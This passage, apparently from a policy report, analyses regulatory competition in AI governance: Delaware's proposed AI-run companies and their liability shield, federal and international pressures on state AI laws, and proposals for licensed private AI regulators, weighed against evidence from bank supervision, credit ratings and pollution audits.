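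Courts in other states might not cooperate either. Under the draft, Delaware law would govern an AIC's liability for injuries unless the usual rules for choosing between states' laws required otherwise. If an AIC injured someone in Ohio, an Ohio court would probably apply Ohio law to the injury, but it would normally use the chartering state's law to decide whether the AIC's owner must also pay. The Innovation Attorney, a legal newsletter, reports that scholars have begun to ask whether courts in other states would defer to the chartering state's law on that question when the victim is one of their own residents.

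Unlike the shareholders in the charter debate, an AIC's victims could be people with no connection to the company. If courts elsewhere respected the liability shield, Delaware would collect the fees while people in other states bore much of the uncompensated harm.

### Fees, safeguards and objections

Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's secretary of state, told the AI Commission that a new kind of company would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues". Each AIC would pay $1,000 a year in tax, so a test with fifty of them would bring in $50,000 a year, which would hardly matter to the budget. A permanent version could matter, because if Delaware eventually had 200,000 AICs, about a tenth as many as its present companies, they would pay $200 million a year.

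The same official would set the minimum capital, chair the committee and appoint two of its ten voting members. The governor, who appoints the secretary of state, would appoint four more, so the governor's side would hold seven of the ten votes. The attorney general, the chief justice and the chair of the AI Commission would have the other three. Nobody could appeal the committee's decision on an application. Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, points to another conflict of interest. Patibanda-Sanchez set out the plan in *Fortune* with John Nay, the founder of Norm Ai, which leads the partnership developing the sandbox's framework.

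Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) stress the safeguards in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. Criminal and consumer-protection law would still apply in full. Officials could suspend an AIC or ask a court to dissolve it. Before doing business, an AIC would have to disclose that it is part of a temporary test and that Delaware doesn't endorse it, and explain where to complain.

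The draft contains another safeguard that they don't mention. An AIC may test its service only with a "counterparty", which the draft defines as an entity, not an individual. Read literally, this definition would keep AICs from selling to consumers during the test. But it would not protect bystanders whose data an agent exposed or whose property it damaged, and they would get no warning that the agent was in charge.

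Outsiders would also find it hard to learn what went wrong. The records that companies submit would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, says this exemption raises questions about accountability. The committee would have to publish a final report, but the deadline would be six months after the last test ends.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that companies run by AI agents are already possible, and that they will move offshore unless the United States lets them operate under supervision. An offshore company that wanted American customers would still be subject to many American laws, so the threat is more serious with anonymous businesses than with legitimate ones. But anonymous operators seem unlikely to volunteer for a test with capital requirements and audits.

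The argument also supports registration more strongly than it supports a shield. Nay argued in 2023 that several states' laws don't clearly prevent an AI agent from running a company. If so, businesses can already try having an AI agent run an ordinary limited liability company, and the AIC mainly adds regulatory waivers and extra protection for the owner. Zeberkiewicz answers that the shield gives companies a reason to enter the sandbox. That may be true, but it does not show that the information Delaware would gain is worth the cost to victims.

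The law professor Andrew Baker told the *Financial Times* that the shield looked too generous and its supporters had not justified it well enough, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Jenkins, who writes for corporate lawyers, asks why anyone would want to protect "the owners of Skynet", the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films.

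The proposal was still a draft on November 19, 2026, when Quinn reported nobody had introduced it in the legislature. Representative Cyndie Romer, who sits on the subcommittee behind it, had said legislators would not consider it until 2027.

The draft's waivers cover only Delaware's rules, so they would not exempt anyone from the frontier AI laws. But one clause would let the committee agree with other states and countries to recognise one another's test companies. If several governments signed, an AIC could get approval from the most lenient one and operate in all of them.

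### Are governments weakening their AI rules?

The AIC shows that a state can have a financial motive to be lenient. To find out whether competition is driving AI law more widely, we need to look at whether the rules have become stricter or more lenient, and why.

California, New York and Illinois have all added duties, and Illinois, the last to act, went furthest. Counting only the laws that passed can miss a race to weaken rules, however, because officials who fear losing companies may block a bill or weaken it before it passes. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, though his main objections were different. New York seems to have brought its law close to California's more to make the rules uniform than to attract companies from California, which would have called for a weaker law.

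Colorado is the best American example of a retreat. Its 2024 law required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions, such as hiring and lending. Governor Jared Polis signed it reluctantly, warning that it might hold back the state's technology industry, and local founders and investors campaigned against it. In August 2025 legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026. In 2026 they rewrote it to rely more on telling people when AI systems affect them and less on a broad duty to prevent discrimination.

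Fear of losing business played a part in Colorado. The law covered employers and lenders that use AI as well as developers, and an employer can avoid rules about hiring in Colorado by hiring elsewhere. But Polis also preferred a single federal law, legislators struggled to agree on workable definitions, and President Trump's executive order of December 2025 singled out Colorado's law for criticism. We can't tell how much each factor mattered.

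Texas narrowed its law before passing it. A bill from late 2024 resembled Colorado's, with duties for companies that develop or use high-risk systems. The version Governor Abbott signed in June 2025 mainly bans intentional misuse, such as designing a system to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. It also creates its own sandbox. Opponents had warned that the first bill would discourage investment, at a time when Texas was attracting very large data centres. The timing is consistent with lawmakers fearing they would lose those data centres, but ordinary lobbying by local businesses would have produced the same result.

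The EU postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems, moving those due in August 2026 back by 16 months and those due in August 2027 back by 12 months. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, had asked for a two-year pause. The European Commission said, correctly, that the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready, but it also presented the delay as a way to make European business more competitive.

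A company that sells in Europe can't escape these duties by moving, so the EU worried less about companies leaving than about European companies falling behind American and Chinese rivals. Making the law harder to escape would not ease that worry.

Governments have added duties for the few developers of the largest models but reduced or delayed duties that would fall on thousands of ordinary businesses. A simple explanation, which doesn't depend on competition between states, is that legislators find it easier to regulate a handful of rich companies, most of them based in another state, than businesses that employ voters in their own districts.

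### Congress as Delaware's real rival

Congress also limits competition between states, because it can replace any part of corporate law with a federal rule. The charter debate long neglected this limit. The law professor Mark Roe (2003) argued in *Delaware's Competition* that this power makes the federal government, not another state, Delaware's most important rival. If Delaware favors managers or shareholders too much, the losing side can complain to Congress or to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market.

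Roe gives the example of mergers that force out minority shareholders. In the 1970s the SEC considered strict rules against them. In 1977, while the SEC might still have adopted them, the Delaware Supreme Court required such mergers to have a proper business purpose. The SEC settled for a milder rule in 1979, and Delaware dropped its business purpose test in 1983. Neither change in Delaware's law required any action by a rival state.

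Roe argues that we can't learn from Delaware what unrestrained competition would produce, because its legislators and judges have always worked under the threat of federal intervention. They could not have raced all the way to the bottom or to the top if Congress objected. The share-price studies can't separate the effect of this threat from the effect of competition between states, since the threat affects Delaware law even if no one carries it out.

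Romano replies that Congress intervenes too rarely and too unpredictably to guide Delaware's choices. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, and the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010 after a financial crisis. Both laws added rules on corporate governance, but Delaware could hardly have prevented either by changing its own law a little. If federal action depends mostly on market crashes, Delaware's legislators can do nothing useful to avoid it, so they will focus on companies instead.

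In *Symbiotic Federalism and the Structure of Corporate Law* (2005), Kahan and Rock agree with Romano that the federal government usually leaves Delaware alone, and with Roe that Delaware has reason to worry, because a single federal law could destroy much of the value of its charters. The danger is greatest when a scandal makes the public angry and politicians want someone to blame. Delaware therefore tries to avoid looking political by leaving most controversial questions to judges, who decide one case at a time and explain their decisions in technical language that seldom makes the news.

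The middle position seems the most persuasive, because it explains both why Delaware is cautious and why its rules don't closely match federal demands. It also makes SB 21 look risky. Delaware's legislature overrode its own judges in 36 days to satisfy controlling shareholders, the kind of visible political act that Kahan and Rock thought the state had learned to avoid. Delaware may have taken this risk because it saw little danger in 2025 of federal action on behalf of shareholders, and a higher authority restrains a state only if it might disagree with what the state is doing.

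### Washington and the states' AI laws

The AIC proposal has already drawn the kind of attention Roe described. On October 26, 2026, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Meyer asking for documents about safety assessments and the industry's role in the plan. In an announcement reposted by Targeted News Service, the committee complained of "potential for harm" and a "lack of transparency". Comer warned that the inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting what states do on AI. Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter.

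This happened before anyone had introduced the bill, so at least one powerful member of Congress watches Delaware closely. But a committee chairman can't overrule a state unless Congress passes a law, and the committees of the Congress that meets in January 2027 need not continue the inquiry. If Delaware narrows the liability shield before introducing the bill, that will be good evidence for Roe's theory. If it changes nothing, Romano's doubts about federal threats will look stronger.

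Comer's letter is unusual because it objects to a state being too lenient. Most federal pressure on state AI law has gone the other way:

- **The moratorium.** In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the ban on July 1 by 99 votes to 1. Supporters tried to revive the idea in that year's defence bill and failed.
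- **The executive order.** In December 2025 President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws the administration considered too burdensome, and it asked for a proposal that Congress could pass to override them.

An executive order can't displace a state law by itself. The administration needs a court to find that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal law, and the Supreme Court's 2023 decision on California's pork rules made one such argument harder to make. The threat of losing money could still influence a state that needs the money, but it did not stop the strictest frontier laws. Hochul signed New York's act days after the order, and Illinois passed its audit requirement the following year.

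Congress has moved slowly. In February 2026 two House Republicans, Brian Babin and Jay Obernolte, asked the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to review existing state and federal AI rules (House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *SST Leaders Request GAO Review of Federal and State AI Regulations*). By early December members had made three major proposals on frontier AI: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), none would override stronger state laws.

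These bills and the moratorium would affect competition between states very differently. A federal minimum stops states from undercutting one another but lets Illinois keep its audit. States can still be too lenient under a federal maximum, though it does stop Illinois from imposing costs on developers elsewhere. The moratorium would have set only a maximum, because it would have blocked state laws without replacing them with federal safety duties.

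Roe's theory therefore applies only partly to AI. Delaware has faced possible federal intervention for decades and knows roughly what provokes it. State legislators writing AI laws face one branch of government that wants to strike down strict laws, members of Congress who want to add stricter ones, and a committee chairman who objects to a lenient one. A state trying to avoid federal intervention could not easily tell whether to strengthen or weaken its law.

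### Nobody above national governments

EU law prevails over Irish law, but no higher authority can overrule the EU, the United States or China. If one of them lets AI developers take risks that threaten people everywhere, the others can bargain, retaliate or put up with it, but they can't overrule it.

Treaties are the usual substitute, but their main weakness is that they bind only countries that join. The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed it that month. It lets each country decide how to apply its principles to private companies and contains no penalties for countries that do little. Such a treaty can give governments a common vocabulary, but a government that undercut the others would lose almost nothing.

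Trade restrictions can make it worthwhile for countries to join an international agreement. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, required its members to stop trading in those chemicals with countries that stayed out. A country that refused to join could not take over the business that members had given up, because it would have had few places to sell the chemicals.

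The global minimum tax of 15% on large multinational companies, which more than 130 countries backed in 2021, works against undercutting more directly. Suppose a company earns $1 billion in a country that taxes it at 5%. That country collects $50 million, and other countries where the company operates can collect the missing $100 million as a top-up tax. The company pays $150 million either way, so it gains nothing by moving its profits. But a powerful country can bargain its way out of much of the scheme. In January 2026, the participating countries agreed to exempt multinationals with American parent companies from the main top-up taxes.

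Market-access rules already do something similar for AI models on sale, but not for models that developers keep in-house. A tax authority can estimate profits from a company's accounts, but a foreign regulator has no comparable record of what an unreleased model can do.

The specialised chips that developers need do cross borders, and only a few countries can make the most advanced ones or the machines that produce them. Those countries could refuse to sell chips to buyers that don't accept inspections and safety rules. The United States took a step in this direction in January 2025 with a rule that tied large chip exports to security requirements, but withdrew it four months later, before most of it took effect. Such conditions would work best on countries that import their chips. They would not restrain the United States unless its suppliers in Taiwan and the Netherlands were willing to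 impose them on their most powerful ally.

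## Letting AI developers choose among licensed regulators

Most AI safety laws give developers no say over who enforces them. One proposal would let developers choose their regulator, which makes it the closest thing in AI policy to the market for corporate charters. Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI alignment and governance at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, call it a regulatory market. The government would decide what regulation must achieve, and each developer would choose a licensed private regulator to hold it to that goal.

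### How a regulatory market would work

Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, proposed the idea, and Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, give the fullest account of it:

1. The government sets an outcome. It may be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as public confidence in road safety.
2. Companies and nonprofits apply for licences to act as regulators. Each has to show that its methods achieve the outcome, and the government licenses several in each field.
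3. Every developer in the field must sign a contract with one of them and pay for its services. It can switch to another later.
4. The private regulator writes the detailed requirements, checks that the developer meets them and can impose fines. It might also build new tools, such as software that searches data from self-driving cars for dangerous behaviour.
5. The government audits the results. It can restrict, suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator that falls short.

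A company that incorporates in Delaware accepts the state's aims as well as its courts. In a regulatory market, however, all the regulators licensed in a country must meet the same goal, so in theory they compete only on cost and convenience. A regulator could also hold licences in several countries, which would let a developer satisfy all those countries' requirements through one set of tests, even if the countries had never agreed on common rules.

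The proposal is meant to solve two problems. The first is that legislatures and agencies can't turn broad aims into technical requirements fast enough. The EU AI Act, for example, requires providers to assess systemic risks but doesn't specify how to measure them or how much risk is acceptable. The second is that governments have therefore left the details to private standards bodies, whose committees consist mostly of engineers from the companies that will use the standards. Hadfield and Clark accept this for screw threads but object when such a committee decides what counts as a biased hiring system. The public also has to pay to read many of these standards, and Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for fourteen of them.

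Proponents expect a market to attract the money and engineers that government lacks. Their main example is the danger that someone will use a frontier model to make a biological weapon. The government would set a date by which every frontier developer must hire a licensed "red team", a group that tries to make a model do harm. A panel of experts would license only teams whose work justified high confidence that a model would not help terrorists. The panel would start with that general standard and add more precise measures as it learned.

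### The fear of lax regulators

A private regulator paid by the developers it regulates has a reason to go easy on them. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge this and rely mainly on the threat of revoking licences to prevent it. They argue that a government could watch five or ten regulators more closely than a thousand companies, and that regulators would report rivals who cheated to win business.

Hadfield and Clark blame two failures on weak government oversight. Credit-rating agencies approved bad mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis, when the law shielded the agencies from liability and no government body formally oversaw them. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing certify much of its own work on the 737 MAX and had too little money to supervise the company properly. Hadfield and Clark concede that their model can't make an unwilling government enforce anything, and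 that the government would still need its own experts.

They also concede that competition fails if there are too few developers to support several regulators. This is a serious problem for frontier AI. If ten regulators shared a thousand clients equally, a regulator would lose 1% of its income when a client left. If three regulators shared six frontier developers equally, a regulator would lose half its income when one left.

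*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) uses game theory to study regulators who care about their own income. In its basic model, a regulator earns money whenever people use an AI product, whether or not the regulator has checked it properly. Careful work only adds costs, so the regulator always gains by being less careful, and harsher penalties for developers don't change that.

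The government could pay a reward for each unsafe developer a regulator catches, but the reward works only while there are enough unsafe developers to catch. In an invented case where everyone uses the product, careful oversight costs 1, punishing an unsafe developer costs 0.5 and the reward is 4.5:

gain from careful work = share of developers that are unsafe × (4.5 − 0.5) − 1

Careful work pays only if more than 25% of developers are unsafe. Once the rest have improved, regulators have a reason to relax again.

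Alalawi and colleagues get better results when users can see each regulator's record and refuse products overseen by a bad one. A careless regulator then loses its income, even if most developers are behaving well. But users have little reason to be so selective when the dangers are to strangers.

### From proposal to legislation

California has passed a much weaker version of the idea. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 originally had the attorney general name private bodies to certify AI systems, and gave certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. By July 2026 the bill instead proposed a seven-member state commission to write safety standards. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) records the California Chamber of Commerce's objection that no seven people could know enough about every field that uses AI.

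The bill that Governor Newsom signed on September 9, 2026 did not include the commission or the legal defence. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to write criteria for "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. A court may consider an audit as evidence but need not treat it as conclusive. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

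SB 813 lacks two essential parts of a regulatory market. It doesn't require developers to hire a verifier, and it doesn't set a level of safety that models must meet. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the framework voluntary. California legislators had tried to require independent audits in several earlier AI bills, but by July 2026 none had become law with that requirement. Business groups argued that there were hardly any qualified auditors and that nobody had settled which standards they should apply. SB 813 starts to address that objection.

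In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a federal draft that came closer to the original idea, the Great American AI Act. A federal centre would license verifiers, and large frontier developers would have to hire one for reviews twice a year. Hadfield supported the draft in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), arguing that voluntary checks suit everyday risks, such as unreliable business software, but catastrophic risks need compulsory checks. If a verifier found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block its release.

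Part of that draft became the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits of the largest developers, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The House sent the bill to two committees on July 23 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Trahan has since revised it, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

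| | Must developers hire a reviewer? | Who decides how much risk is acceptable? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and Clark's model | Yes | The government | Proposal |
| California SB 813 | No | The law doesn't say | Signed; criteria due by January 1, 2028 |
| Great American AI Act draft | Yes, if large | A federal centre, with other agencies | Not law; led to the FRONTIER Act |
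| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, if large | Each developer, in its own framework | Signed; audits begin in 2028 |

Developers may soon choose their own safety auditors even without a new federal law. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside auditors.

### Banks that choose their supervisor

No country has tried a regulatory market for AI, but American banks have long been able to choose their supervisor. A bank with a national charter answers to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal agency, while one with a state charter answers to its state's banking department and either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. A bank can change its charter and keep its branches and customers, much as a company can reincorporate. The Comptroller's office and most state departments get their funding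 from fees paid by the banks they supervise.

A simple comparison of state and national banks could mislead, because weak banks may seek out lenient supervisors. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) avoids this problem by comparing how federal and state examiners treat the same banks under the same rules. The two take turns inspecting many state-chartered banks, on a timetable that the law sets and the bank can't influence.

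Examiners rate each bank from 1, the soundest, to 5. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did, and state examiners were more likely to upgrade them. Banks reported more bad loans and higher capital ratios under federal examiners. Where state examiners were especially lenient compared with federal ones, more banks failed and fewer repaid the government aid they had received in the financial crisis.

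The study shows that two supervisors can apply the same rules very differently, so a bank can gain by choosing between them. It doesn't establish that the states were lenient because they competed for fees. Agarwal and colleagues found that state examiners gave more weight to the local economy and, to some extent, had fewer resources. They found no support for the theory that examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks.

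Evidence on banks that switched supervisors is more direct. Marcelo Rezende's *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings* (2014) found that supervisors rated newly arrived banks higher than similar banks they already oversaw, though the newcomers went on to fail more often. This suggests that supervisors were competing for clients. Richard Rosen's *Is Three a Crowd?* (2003), however, found that banks that switched in the 1980s and 1990s generally earned more afterwards, with little sign that they had become riskier. Some banks may have moved to a supervisor that better understood their business, and others to a less demanding one.

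Letting companies choose their regulator can end very badly, as it did with the Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal agency for savings banks that also depended on fees. Countrywide, the country's largest mortgage lender, switched to its supervision from the Comptroller's in March 2007. A Senate investigation found that Washington Mutual, another bank the agency supervised, had supplied 12% to 15% of its revenue. Washington Mutual collapsed in September 2008, in the largest bank failure in American history.

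Congress abolished the agency in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and made it harder for banks under serious enforcement orders to switch regulators. That restriction is hard to reconcile with regulatory markets, where Hadfield and Clark want switching to be easy so that regulators have to compete. A developer has the most reason to switch just after its regulator has found something wrong.

### Who pays for a credit rating

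Credit-rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but since the 1970s borrowers have mostly paid. Moody's started charging borrowers in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974, so for a few years both agencies rated the same bonds but only Moody's charged the borrowers.

In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), Jiang, Stanford and Xie used this gap as a test. While investors were still paying Standard & Poor's, it rated bonds lower than Moody's did. After it began charging borrowers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase was in bonds that promised larger fees or had weaker credit, where an agency had most to gain from pleasing the borrower. This pattern is hard to explain by better information alone, although a higher rating isn't always a worse one.

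In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) studied the growth of a third credit rating agency, Fitch. As Fitch gained market share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting which borrowers would default. Competition among licensed AI regulators could similarly lower the quality of regulation if the government can't measure that quality well.

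During the mortgage boom, banks could ask several credit rating agencies for a preliminary view and hire the most generous. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the government's inquiry into the financial crisis. In 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for a board that would assign an agency to each new security of this kind. The final law required a study instead, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never set up the board.

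### Auditors assigned at random

Researchers have tested a similar reform on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law required many factories to hire a private auditor each year. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 factories. About half kept hiring and paying their own auditors. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

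- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a common pool.
- They sent technicians to repeat some of the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit on particulates, tiny particles in smoke, when 59% actually did. The reform made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant. Factories then polluted less, presumably because they could no longer count on a false report. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more honest under the new one, so the difference came from their incentives rather than their character.

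This is the strongest evidence that the way developers hire reviewers will matter, but it has two limits. First, the researchers introduced the changes mostly as a package, so nobody can tell how much random assignment would have achieved without the repeat measurements. Second, a technician can measure smoke again the next week, but there is no comparable instrument for measuring the chance that a model will help someone cause a disaster.

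### How the design changes a regulator's incentives

A regulator that cares only about money will be lenient if:

fees it keeps + testing costs it saves > chance of losing its licence × value of the licence

In an invented example, a regulator charges a developer $20 million a year. If the regulator is strict, there is a 30% chance that the developer will leave, an expected loss of $6 million in fees. Skimping on tests saves the regulator another $2 million. Its licence is worth $100 million.

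| Arrangement | Gain from leniency | Chance of being caught needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses and pays; every regulator caught loses its licence | $8 million | 8% |
| The same, but only half of those caught lose their licences | $8 million | 16% |
| Developer can't leave until it fixes the faults found, which cuts the chance of departure to 10% | $4 million | 4% |
| Government assigns the regulator and pays from a common pool | $2 million | 2% |

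SB 813 forbids a verifier to accept a fee that depends on its findings. This helps, but a developer can still hire a different verifier the next year, so its current one has much the same reason to please it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that Anthropic has suggested pooled funding for evaluators. Pooling would weaken the link between an evaluator's income and any single developer.

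An evaluator can depend on an AI company for computing power and access as well as money. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used about $400,000 worth of computing credits to investigate an attack on the AI company Hugging Face that involved OpenAI's models. OpenAI supplied the credits free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, and METR did the work with a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. A common pool could have paid for the credits, but METR would still have needed access to whatever it was investigating, and the law would have to guarantee that access.

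However, assigning developers to regulators guarantees the regulators work, which gives them less reason to invent better tests. Encouraging that invention was the main purpose of the market. A government could keep some of the incentive by assigning more developers to the regulators whose findings proved most accurate, much as the Gujarat experiment paid more for accuracy.

Deterrence depends on whether the government can detect poor oversight before anyone is hurt. If it learned of problems only from disasters, and disasters were expected less than once a century, a lenient regulator's yearly chance of being caught would be below 1%, too low for any arrangement in the table to deter leniency. If the government repeated a fifth of all reviews and spotted skimping half the time, the chance would be 10%. That would be enough to deter leniency under every arrangement except the one in which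 half of the regulators caught keep their licences.

Repeating a review is useful only if the test measures the danger. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard for AI services that requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. An inspector can count refusals easily, but a developer can train a model to pass and still leave it vulnerable to cleverly worded requests. A government could make cheating harder by giving each regulator a model with hidden flaws and checking which flaws the regulator finds. This would test the regulator's ability to find known kinds of flaws, but not unknown ones.

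Hadfield admits in the Washington Examiner that tests able to show a frontier model is safe "don't exist yet", and argues that a market would pay people to develop them. That may be right, but until such tests exist, the government can't reliably tell a careful regulator from a lenient one. The licensing system would be weakest in its first years, when regulators were competing for their first clients. The system suits self-driving cars better, because the government can compare accident rates every month.

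Punishing a regulator after its client fails is difficult when there are few other regulators. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from Enron in 2000 and collapsed after Enron did. Andersen's collapse should have frightened other auditors, but it also left only four large firms. In 2005 prosecutors settled with one of them, KPMG, over illegal tax shelters instead of putting it on trial, and the fear of losing another firm probably influenced them. A government with three licensed AI regulators would have the same difficulty punishing one of them.

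Liability to victims is another possible penalty, and it doesn't require the government to close anyone down. Clark and Hadfield see some hope in the private firms that certify medical devices, but those firms have failed too. The German company TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of a French manufacturer that was secretly filling breast implants with industrial silicone. TÜV said the manufacturer had deceived it, but a French appeals court held in 2021 that TÜV had been negligent, which made compensation possible for many of the women affected. By contrast, the draft Great American AI Act included a liability shield for verifiers, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Hadfield and Clark blame the same kind of protection for part of the rating agencies' failure.
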